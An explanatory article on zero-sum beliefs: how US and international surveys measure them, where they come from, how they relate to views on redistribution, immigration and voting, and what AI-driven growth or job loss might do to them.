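# Zero-Sum Beliefs and the Politics of AI Gains and Job Loss

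## What a zero-sum belief is and how surveys measure it

A zero-sum belief is the belief that gains for one person, group or country mean losses for others. Examples are the beliefs that immigrants' earnings leave less money for the native-born and that a country can profit from trade only if its partner loses. Such a belief may be true or false in a given case. Psychologists and economists study zero-sum beliefs because they correlate with people's views on taxes, immigration and trade. They are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI may raise total output while taking over paid work that people now do, and the public may see this as an overall gain or as a transfer from workers to the owners of machines. No published study has yet compared a general measure of zero-sum belief with views on AI policy, so much of what anyone can say about the connection is inferred from other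 issues. How far to trust that inference depends first on what the existing surveys actually measure.

The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game the rewards are fixed, so one side's gains equal the other side's losses and the two sum to zero. Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues point out in *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) that pure cases are rare outside of games; even a tennis match, which one player has to lose, gives both players exercise. The idea that people see the world as zero-sum goes back to the anthropologist George Foster, who in the 1960s described an "image of limited good" among villagers in rural Mexico. Davidai and Tepper review the research since then in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (2023) and stress that the belief is subjective. It can differ from the actual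 distribution of resources, and people act on it whether or not it is correct.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output. Workers receive 60, and the owners of businesses and machines receive 40. AI then raises output to 110, and each group receives 55. Workers have lost 5 and owners have gained 15. This change is positive-sum, meaning that total gains exceed total losses, even though some people lose. The table compares it with a zero-sum change, in which gains equal losses, and a negative-sum change, in which losses exceed gains.

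| | Total | Workers | Owners | Change for workers | Change for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | | |
| Positive-sum change | 110 | 55 | 55 | −5 | +15 |
| Zero-sum change | 100 | 55 | 45 | −5 | +5 |
| Negative-sum change | 95 | 50 | 45 | −10 | +5 |

In the positive-sum case, owners could give some of their gain to workers. A transfer of 5 brings workers back to 60 and leaves owners with 50, while a transfer of 15 returns owners to 40 and lifts workers to 70. Any amount in between leaves both sides better off than before the change. In the zero-sum case, a transfer of 5 returns both sides to where they started, so no transfer can leave both better off. In the negative-sum case, workers would still be 5 short even if owners gave up their whole gain of 5.

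To a worker, though, the first two changes feel the same, because pay falls from 60 to 55 in both. The extra 10 units that would make compensation affordable show up in national accounts and company profits, but the worker can't tell from a payslip whether they exist. Even if they do, that doesn't mean anybody will share them. A worker who expects owners to keep all 15 is making a prediction about politics, which may well be a good one.

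The example also helps distinguish zero-sum belief from similar attitudes, such as envy. If AI had raised output to 110, with workers still at 60 and owners at 50, nobody would have lost anything. A worker who resents the owners' 50 while accepting that it took nothing from workers is envious but doesn't hold a zero-sum belief about the change.

Caring about relative gains, meaning how much one side gains compared with another, is a preference, and people can hold it while seeing the facts accurately. Some workers would turn down a move from 60/40 to 62/48 because their share of output, the labour share, would fall from 60 percent to about 56, even though they know they would be 2 units richer. In the main example, the same workers would want a transfer of 11, which gives them 66 of the 110 and restores their old share, although a transfer of 5 would cover their loss. This preference is easy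 to confuse with a zero-sum belief because shares and ranks really are zero-sum. One side's share of the total can rise only if the other's falls, however fast the total grows.

A worker who correctly expects to lose 5 need not think the economy is a fixed pie. Stefanie Stantcheva, a Harvard economist who has done much of the recent work on the subject, makes a similar point about trade in *The Roots of Our Zero-Sum Moment* (2026), an interview with the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation. She says trade may enlarge the total, but people whose community or occupation sees none of the gain experience it as a loss, and researchers should not dismiss their view as a bias. Whether a situation is zero-sum can also depend on the period considered. If a colleague gets a promotion today, you do not, but over some years the colleague's work may help the company grow and raise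 everyone's pay.

### The four questions and the index

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, by Chinoy, Nunn, Stantcheva and a fourth co-author, contains the most thorough measure to date. It was published in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026. The team surveyed about 20,400 US residents online in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. The questionnaire took 20 to 30 minutes, and the team dropped anyone who finished in under ten. Quotas kept the sample close to the population in age, gender, income and race, but 48 percent of respondents had a four-year degree, compared with 35 percent of the population.

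Respondents read four statements and marked each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Subject | The statement in brief | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups | When one ethnic group in the US grows richer, the other groups generally pay for it | 0.55 |
| Citizenship | When residents without US citizenship do better economically, citizens generally bear the cost | 0.40 |
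| Trade | When one trading country makes more money, the other generally makes less | 0.52 |
| Income | When one income class gains wealth, the other classes usually lose by it | 0.52 |

Chinoy and colleagues used several subjects because any single answer mixes a general outlook with opinions about that subject. A liberal may reject the citizenship statement out of sympathy for immigrants and accept the income statement out of distrust of the rich. They wanted to measure the general tendency to hold zero-sum beliefs across many subjects, which they call a zero-sum mindset.

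The researchers combined the answers into one index using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the weighted sum of several variables that captures the most variation among respondents. In outline, each answer becomes a number from 1 to 5, the analysis gives each question a weight, and the weighted answers add up to a score. The researchers then subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range between the lowest and highest possible scores, so that the index runs from 0 (strong disagreement with everything) to 1 (strong agreement with everything). Someone who chooses the middle option on all four questions scores about 0.5.

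The more closely the four answers move together, the better one number can summarize them. If they were unrelated, no weighted sum would capture much more than a quarter of the variation. The first component captures about 58 percent (an eigenvalue of 2.30, where 4 would mean that the four questions were interchangeable). All four weights are positive and fairly similar, and a plain average of the answers gives almost the same results. The *Supplemental Appendix* to the article by Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues lists the correlations between pairs of questions. The ethnic and income answers have the highest correlation, at 0.57, followed by ethnic groups and trade at 0.54 and trade and income at 0.47. The citizenship question correlates least with the others, at 0.37 with trade, 0.33 with ethnic groups and only 0.29 with income, so views on citizenship account for about 8 percent of the variation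 in views on income. The second component, which is much weaker, is almost entirely a contrast between the citizenship answers and those on income and ethnic groups.

Chinoy and colleagues read all this as a sign of a single underlying outlook. That seems a fair reading of the questions about ethnic groups, trade and income, but it fits the citizenship question less well. Their main results hardly change when they leave that question out, which is reassuring but also suggests that the question adds little to the index.

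Two people can both score near the average on the index and disagree on every question. Taken at face value, the weights give a score of about 0.46 to a respondent who strongly agrees about citizenship and trade and strongly disagrees about ethnic groups and income, and about 0.54 to someone who gives the opposite answers.

All four statements are also about money. Andrews Fearon and colleagues analysed 821 US respondents' answers to an older eight-statement scale on life as a zero-sum game. Agreement with its three economic statements was 0.83 standard deviations higher than with the other five, a large gap by the usual conventions, and a model with two separate factors fitted the answers much better than a model with one. So the index of Chinoy and colleagues covers several kinds of group, but it may be less informative about how people see friendship, status or politics.

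### Who scores high and who scores low

The average score is 0.514 and the standard deviation is 0.211. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of respondents should fall between 0.30 and 0.73. The typical American in the survey is close to neutral, and strong zero-sum thinkers are a minority. Agreement is most common on income, where "agree" was the most frequent answer. On trade, more people chose "neither agree nor disagree".

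Age makes the clearest difference. With other traits held fixed, people over 60 score about 0.08 below those aged 18 to 29, or two fifths of a standard deviation. Black respondents score between 0.04 and 0.05 above White respondents, men 0.03 above women, and people born in the United States nearly 0.04 above immigrants. Households in the lowest income bracket score a little higher than the rest. Economic growth in youth and family history, covered in the next section, may explain some of these gaps. Stantcheva also told EIG that city dwellers are more zero-sum than rural people, and that so are people with advanced degrees such as PhDs, though the article describes the pattern for postgraduates as less robust than the others.

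In the interview, Stantcheva describes zero-sum thinking as evenly spread across the political spectrum, but in the article Democrats score somewhat higher on average. In the appendix's regression, strong Democrats score about 0.06 higher than independents, and strong Republicans score about the same as independents. That gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the two parties' distributions overlap almost entirely, so both descriptions are defensible. The parties differ more on individual subjects. Democrats are more zero-sum about ethnic groups, trade and income, and Republicans about citizenship.

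None of these traits predicts an individual's score well. Even together, age, gender, race, birthplace, income, education, party and state of residence account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

### What the index misses

Chinoy and colleagues state in a footnote that they count negative-sum beliefs as zero-sum. A respondent who thinks the rich take 5 from the poor and one who thinks the rich destroy 10 in order to take 5 give the same answer and get the same score. These are separate cases in the table above, because a transfer can undo the damage only in the first.

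Agreement with the statements is similarly ambiguous, though the article gives this less attention. Three of the four statements are about gains at others' expense, not about the total. In the main example, where output rises to 110, workers lose 5 and owners gain 15, so a third of the owners' gain is matched by workers' losses. Someone who knows all the figures could reasonably agree that the owners gained at the workers' expense, and would then be counted with people who think output never grows.

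One of the team's own checks illustrates the difficulty. In the last wave, they offered respondents entry into a $1,000 lottery for correctly guessing whether an academic study had found that "some" or "none" of the increase in the incomes of the richest 1 percent over 50 years came at the expense of the poorest half. About 85 percent chose "some", the correct answer, and they scored about 0.10 higher on the index than those who chose "none". The researchers take this as evidence that the index reflects what people really believe when money is at stake, and it does support that. But someone who thinks growth is positive-sum and still leaves some people worse off would also choose "some".

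Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, describe a tendency among survey respondents to agree with whatever a question asserts, regardless of its content. The four statements are vulnerable to this bias because agreeing with any of them counts as zero-sum. A respondent who strongly agrees with all four out of politeness or boredom scores 1. Such respondents raise both the average score and the correlations between questions, which makes the underlying outlook look more unified than it is.

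Chinoy and colleagues tested for this in the later waves by asking respondents to choose between two opposing statements, such as that the rich mostly created their wealth without taking it from others, or that they mostly took it. They excluded the 4.1 percent who directly contradicted their earlier answers. Among the remaining 5,337, a respondent who scored 0.10 higher on the original index scored about 0.07 higher on the new one. The first component explained half of the variation, down from 58 percent, so the answers still had a common element in the new format, though a weaker one.

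Respondents who read carefully also score as less zero-sum. The team first removed the 19 percent who admitted to inattention or relied heavily on extreme or middle answers, and the average fell to about 0.50. They then checked whether respondents had followed an instruction, buried in a block of text, to tick both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" on a question about the media. Removing everyone who failed any of the tests, 52 percent of the sample, lowered the average to about 0.47. Part of the drop may reflect who remains after so many people are removed. Still, the average moves from just above the neutral point to just below it, which would undercut a headline claim that Americans lean zero-sum.

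Outside the United States, researchers mostly have to rely on a single question in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Respondents place themselves on a scale from 1, "People can only get rich at the expense of others", to 10, "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". About 192,000 people in 72 countries have answered it. In one pooled multi-country file listed in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, about 39 percent of those who answered chose a point from 1 to 5, the zero-sum half of the scale. Roughly 8 percent chose 1, and 16 percent chose 10. These figures are unweighted, so they are not representative of any population.

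Chinoy and colleagues put the World Values Survey question to 8,801 of their American respondents to compare it with their own four-statement index. The correlation was 0.18, which is statistically significant but means that the two measures share only about 3 percent of their variation. A single question is noisier than four, and this one deals only with getting rich. The wording may matter too. The World Values Survey question asks whether wealth is fixed or can grow, whereas the four American statements mostly concern whether some people gain at the expense of others. Someone who has seen output rise from 100 to 110 while wages fell could consistently believe both that wealth grows and that some people gain at others' expense. Chinoy and colleagues regard the World Values Survey question as a reasonable measure of zero-sum thinking around the world, but with a correlation this low, it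 seems safer to treat findings from the two measures as evidence about related beliefs than about the same belief.

### Why answers differ by subject

The weak link between the citizenship and income questions means that many people are zero-sum about immigrants but not about the rich, or the reverse. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) found, across six studies with 3,223 participants, that liberals and conservatives both saw life as zero-sum when it suited their side. Conservatives did so when something challenged the status quo, and liberals when something upheld it. Immigration changes the existing order, while large fortunes are part of it, so the same tendency leads each side to answer the two questions in opposite ways.

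Davidai and Tepper trace the differences to psychological conditions that vary by topic, namely a sense of threat, real or imagined scarcity, and a lack of careful thought. Threat most directly affects whom people see as gaining at others' expense. People are readier to believe that the powerful gain at the expense of the weak than the reverse, because the first idea is more alarming. They also tend to think that other countries gain at their own country's expense, and not the other way round. A respondent who feels secure in a job but uneasy about newcomers may therefore hold zero-sum beliefs about newcomers but not about jobs. Sometimes the facts also differ between topics. Residents of a town with a fixed number of homes really do compete for housing, so one who holds zero-sum beliefs about housing but not about trade could be right about both.

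Zero-sum beliefs about one subject can also change while a person's general outlook stays the same. Davidai and Tepper cite research in which men who perceived discrimination against men became more zero-sum about gender, but their general view of society did not change. In research on race, zero-sum beliefs about race predicted attitudes to discrimination better than general zero-sum beliefs did. None of the four statements in the American index mentions machines, software or the companies that own them. The closest are the income statement, for whether AI's owners gain at workers' expense, and the trade statement, for whether one country's lead in AI is another's loss. If AI resembles race and gender in this respect, a direct question about who loses when others gain from AI would predict views on AI policy better than the general index does.

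## Where zero-sum beliefs come from

The villagers George Foster studied in Michoacán, Mexico, had good reason to think that one family's gain was another's loss. In peasant villages like theirs, land had been scarce for generations and grew scarcer as the population rose and the soil deteriorated. Farmers ploughed with oxen and used hand tools that had barely changed in centuries, so extra work brought almost no extra income. Foster judged in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965) that a peasant who saw the village economy as zero-sum was "usually very near the truth".

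Foster argued that villagers applied the same logic to things without a fixed supply, such as friendship, health and a mother's love. When he traced how new pottery techniques had spread through the village of Tzintzuntzan, every potter claimed to have thought of them independently, since admitting to copying a neighbour would have meant admitting to taking something.

Money from outside the village, such as seasonal wages from the United States or help from a rich patron, might provoke envy, but nobody in the village lost anything by it, and villagers with a patron took care to advertise where their good fortune came from. Foster therefore expected the outlook to fade once people had real opportunities to get ahead, and he thought this was already happening. But he inferred the belief from how villagers behaved, and none of them ever described the world to him in these terms.

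### How a static economy sustains discouraging beliefs

Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, turned Foster's idea into a mathematical model. It deals with what they call demotivating beliefs, such as the fear that success will attract witchcraft, which lead people to expect less from effort than effort really brings. Two people meet, and each chooses how hard to work. The first person's true payoff is

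A(√x₁ − α√x₂) − ½x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two people's efforts, A is the level of technology, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each person's output that comes at the other's expense. Someone with a demotivating belief of strength θ counts only a fraction 1 − θ of their own output and so works less, choosing an effort of (1 − θ)²A².

When A = 10 and α = 0.5, if both people see the returns to effort accurately, each produces 100, loses 50 to the other and spends 50 in effort, which leaves nothing. If both discount their output by half, each produces 50, loses 25 and spends 12.5, which leaves 12.5. The mistaken belief makes both better off because they put less effort into a wasteful contest. But if only one of them holds it, that person ends up at −12.5 and the other at 25.

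The belief therefore benefits its holders only when they deal mostly with one another. Bergeron and colleagues let σ stand for the probability that a person meets someone who shares their belief rather than a random member of the population. If people copy those who do well, the belief that takes over has strength σα. With α at 0.5 and σ at 0.4, people discount their own output by a fifth. This discounting raises material welfare in the short run, but Bergeron and colleagues conclude that it lowers growth in the long run, which would help preserve the conditions that favour the belief.

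Bergeron and colleagues tested parts of the theory in Kananga, a city of about 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that has no reliable electricity or running water. Residents who saw life as more zero-sum reported more envy. Those whose home villages had more rain during their first 20 years, and so presumably better harvests, saw life as less zero-sum. The average score on a six-question index of zero-sum beliefs fell from 0.372 in 2015 to 0.158 in 2019, a drop of more than one standard deviation. Between the two surveys, a violent conflict had brought a large inflow of foreign aid, which the researchers think people saw as increasing the total resources available. However, the surveys had different respondents, and only the timing links the drop to the aid.

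The team also ran an experiment with 124 of the residents. In one version, groups of about eight took a French test, and only the top two scorers won large payments. In the other, each person drew a marble from a basket and put it back, so one person's win did not reduce anyone else's chances. Participants could then pay 100 francs to cut another player's payout by 500. They did this to winners 44 percent of the time after the test and 22 percent after the draw. Zero-sum competition evidently provokes spite, but the experiment measured behaviour rather than belief. The two versions also differed in whether people won by skill or luck, and losing a test may upset people more than losing a draw.

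### Family history in the United States

Chinoy and colleagues asked their American respondents to rate their household's income on a five-step scale, from far below average to far above it. Respondents also rated the households in which they, their father and their paternal grandfather grew up, which gives a rough record of four generations. The survey also covered where parents and grandparents were born and raised, and whether any ancestor had been a slave. The table gives differences on the 0-to-1 index of zero-sum mindset, with age, gender, education, party, race and state held constant.

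| Experience | Difference in index | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Each income step gained between great-grandparents and respondent | −0.022 | −0.10 |
| Respondent born abroad | −0.041 | −0.19 |
| Respondent born in the US, a parent born abroad | −0.029 | −0.13 |
| Parents born in the US, a grandparent born abroad | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Immigrant share 10 points higher in grandparents' home counties, 1860–1920 | −0.004 | −0.02 |
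| An enslaved ancestor | +0.084 | +0.40 |
| Enslaved share 10 points higher in parents' home counties, 1860 | +0.005 | +0.02 |

Respondents whose families climbed two steps over the four generations, from far below average to average, score about 0.04 lower on zero-sum beliefs. When Chinoy and colleagues looked at each generation separately, a rise by the grandparents or parents was associated with about as large a difference as the respondent's own rise. Respondents whose families had risen were less zero-sum, but those whose families had fallen were not significantly more zero-sum, and the researchers leave the reason open.

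The mobility question is about income "compared with other families", so it measures rank. Not every family can move from below average to above it, however fast the economy grows. Stantcheva told EIG that what matters is whether people feel they are doing better than their parents. Growth could in principle give everyone that feeling, but the survey did not include a question on exactly that.

The mobility finding may also reflect biased memory, since people who already see life as a struggle over fixed resources may remember their family's past more bleakly. The analysis is also missing about a third of respondents. Chinoy and colleagues repeated it with scores based on ancestors' occupations, which are less open to interpretation than relative income, and again found weaker zero-sum beliefs among people whose families had moved up. Biased memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain the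 result, but families that rise may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record.

The findings on immigrant neighbours depend less on impressions, because respondents only had to know where their grandparents grew up, and the immigrant share there came from the census. The immigrant share in the respondent's own home county made no difference, so Chinoy and colleagues suggest that grandparents learned from their neighbours' success and passed the outlook down. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is very small.

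The largest number in the table, for enslaved ancestry, is also the hardest to interpret. Among Black respondents, those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored only 0.020 higher than those who did not. Among White respondents, the difference was 0.144. The researchers attribute the smaller difference to the effects of slavery and the racism that followed on all Black Americans, whatever their own ancestry. In addition, 44 percent of Black respondents did not know whether they had enslaved ancestors, and the main analysis counts them as having none.

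Neither point explains why the White figure is so high, but careless responding may be part of the reason. In the later waves, nearly 5 percent of respondents said that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans applied to their ancestors, although people of Japanese descent make up well under 1 percent of the US population. People who tick "yes" or "agree" without reading would report more ancestral suffering and score as more zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues say that their core results hold among the most attentive respondents, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation, but the 0.144 still deserves little weight. The county results avoid this problem and show effects in the same direction, though much smaller.

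### Growing up with growth

The best evidence that economic conditions shape zero-sum beliefs comes from the World Values Survey. For about 91,000 respondents, Chinoy and colleagues calculated how fast income per person grew in the respondent's country during their first 20 years of life. They compared people of different ages within the same country and survey, and controlled for anything shared by everyone born in the same year. Because countries boomed and stagnated at different times, this separates the effect of growing up in good times from the effect of being older.

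Each additional percentage point of annual growth went with a zero-sum belief score 0.0037 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about ±0.002. That is a small effect, given that an extra point a year for 20 years leaves a country more than a fifth richer than it would have been. The design is better than a comparison of rich and poor countries, but growth often comes with peace and better schooling, which might be what changes people's outlook.

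In the United States, the incomes of the poorer half of the population grew by between 12 and 88 percent per decade before 1970, and by between −5 and 14 percent per decade since. Younger cohorts are more zero-sum, which is consistent with this slowdown. But if the cross-country estimate also held within the United States, annual growth would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to produce the gap of about 0.08 in zero-sum beliefs between Americans over 60 and those under 30. This calculation is rough because the two surveys use different questions, but it suggests that average growth accounts for a small part of the gap. Growth that reaches poorer households may matter more, as Stantcheva argues, although the cross-country analysis did not measure who received the gains.

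Ageing may explain some of the rest. According to UChicago News' *Listen to grandma—life’s not a zero-sum game*, the psychologists Veronica Vazquez-Olivieri and Boaz Keysar and the sociologist Tamar Kricheli-Katz ran four experiments with nearly 2,500 people, comparing adults aged 18 to 30 with adults aged 65 to 80. The older group agreed less with statements such as "If somebody gets rich, someone has to get poor." They were also less likely to think employees were competing at a fictional company where everyone could earn a top rating and a bonus. When the team compared waves of the World Values Survey across decades, they found that people became less zero-sum as they aged, and that today's young people are more zero-sum than earlier generations were when young.

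Stantcheva partly disagrees. In the EIG interview, she attributes the American pattern to generation rather than age. She says that in emerging economies, where the young have usually seen faster growth than their elders did, the young are less zero-sum. The two accounts are compatible if ageing lowers the belief everywhere and a strong enough boom can outweigh that effect. It is unclear how much age and generation each contribute in the United States, because no one can randomly assign people to an age or a birth year.

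### Threat, scarcity and quick judgments

Davidai and Tepper review experiments in which psychologists randomly assigned people to situations. The results show that zero-sum beliefs also respond to immediate circumstances.

Feeling threatened makes people see others' gains as their own losses. Americans are more likely to believe that China gains at the expense of the United States than at the expense of countries in which they have no stake. Americans saw the relationship with China as less zero-sum when researchers reassured them that the United States was ahead. Employees with an assertive boss became more convinced than those with an approachable boss that one colleague's success meant another's failure.

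Scarcity has a similar effect, even when it is only perceived. People became more zero-sum in their thinking after reading dire economic forecasts, or after researchers prompted them to compare themselves with financially successful people. In another study, participants who had seen a run of high college grades expected the next grade to be lower, even though nothing limited the number of high grades.

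Some zero-sum beliefs come from judging too quickly. In *Win–Win Denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2022) asked participants whether each side of an ordinary purchase was better off afterwards. Suppose a customer pays $10 for a meal that is worth $14 to them and costs the restaurant $7 to provide. The customer gains $4 and the restaurant gains $3. Across four main studies, participants often denied that both sides had gained and saw buyers as less likely to benefit than sellers. This was mainly because they confused wealth with money, so the customer seemed $10 poorer. They also tended to overlook that buyers have their own reasons for making a purchase.

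People show less of this denial about barter. Davidai and Tepper cite this finding as evidence against the theory that zero-sum belief is simply inherited from ancestors who competed for scarce food. If it were, people should be most zero-sum about barter, the kind of exchange those ancestors knew.

### What has reduced the belief

Several of the experiments lowered zero-sum belief. People saw company profits as less harmful to society after they considered how profits can pay for better or cheaper products over time. They saw trade as less zero-sum after prompts about its indirect effects, such as foreigners investing their earnings back in the importing country. They also saw simple purchases as less zero-sum after thinking about why a buyer and a seller value the same thing differently. Negotiators were less likely to assume a fixed pie when they expected to have to explain their judgments.

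Davidai and Tepper give no effect sizes or durations for these interventions, and they call for research on lasting remedies that could reach many people. People with training in economics are less likely to see jobs and trade as zero-sum, but they may have been that way before they studied it. Keysar, who taught a negotiation course, told UChicago News that his students arrived thinking every negotiation was zero-sum and cooperated much more by the end of the quarter, but he gave no figures.

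The experiments can show that a particular prompt changes beliefs, but they don't show that the change outlasts the session or spreads to other subjects. The family and growth data cover lifetimes but cannot rule out other causes. The biggest shift in any of this research is the fall of 0.21 in Kananga, and if aid did cause it, people changed their minds because their circumstances had changed. That would fit Foster's view that opportunity has to come first, and Stantcheva's advice to make the world less zero-sum instead of trying to correct people's outlook.

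### If AI brings growth, stalled mobility or both

Faster growth should make the people who grow up with it less zero-sum if it reaches most households. If AI raised annual growth by 3 percentage points from 2027 onwards and the cross-country estimate applied, the effect would still take decades to show in national averages.

| Age in 2027 | Years of faster growth before age 20 | Rise in average growth before 20 (points) | Change in belief (0-to-1 scale) |
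|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.0 | −0.011 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | −0.006 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.75 | −0.003 |
| 20 or over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By 2037 this effect would have reached only adults under 30, who make up about a fifth of American adults. They would have had an average of about six years of faster growth before turning 20, so the average adult's score would have moved by less than 0.001.

The result is similar under a far more generous assumption. If everyone who came of age after 2027 scored 0.08 lower than the adults they replaced, the difference would be as large as today's gap between young and old Americans. After ten years, about one adult in six would be new, and the national average would have fallen by about 0.013, or 6 percent of a standard deviation. If AI instead made the young more zero-sum by the same amount, the average would rise just as slowly.

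If AI kept families in the same economic position and brought little growth, young people would miss the upward mobility and growth associated with less zero-sum belief. In the American data, downward mobility made no significant difference to zero-sum belief, so those data give no clear reason to expect that moving down would make people more zero-sum. But they mostly describe families whose position changed over generations, and they may be a poor guide to the effects of sudden job loss.

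Rapid growth combined with stalled mobility is the hardest case to predict, because growth is associated with less zero-sum thinking and stalled mobility with more. The closest precedent is the recent history of the United States. Total output kept growing after 1970 while the incomes of the poorer half grew slowly or not at all, and the cohorts who grew up in those decades are more zero-sum. This combination would therefore be more likely to keep young people zero-sum than growth alone would be to change their minds. The outcome would depend heavily on who receives the gains, and therefore on how AI affects pay and employment.

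Zero-sum beliefs can also change during adulthood. A 50-year-old who fears losing a job to software faces both threat and scarcity, and the experiments suggest that forecasts of mass unemployment could strengthen zero-sum beliefs before any jobs disappear. Nobody has yet shown this for AI. When Stantcheva spoke to EIG in March 2026, her team was surveying people about AI and their jobs but had no results to share. Any such reaction would probably appear first in beliefs about AI and work, which respond to events more readily than a person's general outlook does.

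## How zero-sum beliefs shape policy views and votes

Americans with stronger zero-sum beliefs tend to want both more redistribution from rich to poor and tighter limits on immigration, a combination that neither major party offers. Chinoy and colleagues found this in the same survey they used to study family history. They propose three ways zero-sum beliefs could affect policy views.

### Three channels from belief to policy

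One channel is the wish to correct a harm. In the first section's example, workers lose 5 and owners gain 15. A person who thinks the owners took that 5 from the workers has a reason to want it returned, much as people want a polluting factory to pay for the damage it does. Chinoy and colleagues expect this wish to be stronger when a richer group harms a poorer one than when a poorer group harms a richer one.

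Zero-sum beliefs can also shape policy views through judgements about whether people obtained their income fairly, and these can justify taking more than repayment requires. Someone who thinks the owners got ahead by squeezing workers may feel that the owners have a weak claim to any of the 15. Survey data can hardly separate this judgement from the wish to correct a harm, because both predict the same views on most policies.

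Self-interest may pull against both. An owner can accept that the gains came out of workers' pay and still want to keep them.

| Channel | Redistribution | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a harm | More support, since the people harmed are the poorer ones | More restriction, but less so if respondents see immigrants as the poorer group |
| Fairness of income | More support | More restriction, with the same qualification |
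| Self-interest | More support among the poor, less among the rich | More restriction among the native-born |

### The size of the link

Chinoy and colleagues combined the answers to several policy questions into four indices, on redistribution, race, gender and immigration, each running from 0 to 1. They then estimated the equation

Yᵢ = αₛ + β × ZeroSumᵢ + XᵢΓ + εᵢ

where Yᵢ is respondent i's score on a policy index and ZeroSumᵢ is the same person's score on the four-statement index. The term αₛ gives each state its own starting level, Xᵢ contains personal traits such as age, income and party, Γ holds the effects of those traits, and εᵢ is whatever remains unexplained. In words, the equation compares people who are alike in the listed traits, and β is the difference in policy views between someone who scores 0 on zero-sum belief and someone who scores 1. The table gives β for redistribution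 at four levels of household income.

| Household income | β with all four statements | β without the income statement |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| $25,000–55,000 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| $55,000–100,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Over $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Few people score 0 or 1 on zero-sum beliefs, and about two thirds score between 0.30 and 0.73. In the poorest households, respondents at the top of that range score about 0.06 higher on the redistribution index than those at the bottom. In the richest households, the gap is about 0.08. The average redistribution score is 0.62, so these are moderate differences among people who mostly lean in favour already.

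Some of the zero-sum statements overlap with the policies they are used to predict. Anyone who agrees that one income class gains at the expense of the others has nearly endorsed redistribution already. Chinoy and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the statement closest to each policy (right-hand column), and the coefficients fell by about half across the policy areas. Three fifths of the original link remained among the richest households but only a third among the poorest, so much of the link among poor households may be a single opinion about the rich, measured as both a zero-sum belief and a policy view. For immigration, β fell from 0.17 to 0.07 without the citizenship statement.

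The link between zero-sum belief and support for redistribution is strongest among people who would probably pay for it. Similarly, zero-sum belief predicts support for gender equality more strongly among men (0.36) than among women (0.22), and support for racial equality more strongly among White respondents (0.16) than among Black respondents (0.09). The link to views on immigration did not clearly depend on whether respondents or their families were immigrants. Chinoy and her co-authors conclude that self-interest cannot explain why zero-sum belief and policy views go together, though they don't claim that it never matters. People who stand to gain from a policy may support it whatever they believe about the economy, which would weaken the link between belief and support in that group.

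Party attachment predicts views on redistribution and immigration more strongly than zero-sum belief does. A one-standard-deviation rise in zero-sum belief goes with 0.13 standard deviations more support for redistribution in the poorest households and 0.19 in the richest, compared with 0.50 for the same rise in attachment to the Democratic Party. On immigration, zero-sum belief goes with a shift of 0.15 towards restriction, and Democratic attachment with a shift of 0.31 away from it. The comparison slightly favours party, because the estimates for zero-sum belief control for party but those for party don't control for zero-sum belief.

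Chinoy and colleagues compared zero-sum belief with seven other outlooks, including trust in government, religiosity and the belief that luck matters more than effort, which economists have long used to explain support for redistribution. Zero-sum belief generally had the larger coefficient. Belief in luck was also associated with views on redistribution, but the link between zero-sum belief and those views remained after controlling for luck and the other outlooks. The two beliefs differ because a person can get rich by luck without making anyone poorer, as a lottery winner does, or work hard to gain at others' expense, as a monopolist may do by overcharging customers.

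The researchers also suggest that zero-sum belief helps explain why older Americans tend to oppose redistribution that might benefit them, while younger ones support it. But by their figures, this contribution can only be small. Multiplying the age gap in zero-sum belief, about 0.08, by even the largest β in the table gives a difference in support of less than 0.02.

### Within and between parties

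Harvard Magazine's *Democrats, Republicans, and Zero-Sum Thinking* (2025) calls the zero-sum mentality "a formula for intense division". Much of that division is within the parties. Democrats with stronger zero-sum beliefs oppose immigration more than other Democrats do, and Republicans with stronger zero-sum beliefs are more willing to accept redistribution than other Republicans. Both patterns remain when Chinoy and colleagues remove the statement most closely related to the policy from their index of zero-sum beliefs.

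Zero-sum belief makes less difference to people's policy views where it agrees with their party's line. It explains less of the variation in views on redistribution among Democrats and on immigration among Republicans. Loyal Republicans, for example, have many other reasons to favour a strict border.

Chinoy and colleagues cite survey estimates that at least 13 percent of Donald Trump's 2016 voters had voted for Barack Obama in 2012, and that 12 percent of Bernie Sanders's 2016 primary supporters went on to vote for Trump. In their own data, self-described moderate and strong Democrats in the top quarter for zero-sum belief were both disproportionately likely to have voted for Trump. The researchers think his rhetoric attracted such voters because it set immigrants against the native-born and China against the United States. Among Republicans, zero-sum belief made no significant difference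 to the Trump vote, perhaps because most of them vote for their party's candidate anyway.

This is weaker evidence than the policy results. Respondents reported their 2016 vote four to seven years later, and some who now call themselves Democrats may not have been Democrats then. Careless answers can also make someone look like a strong Democrat who voted for Trump, and carelessly agreeing with the survey's statements raises the zero-sum score too.

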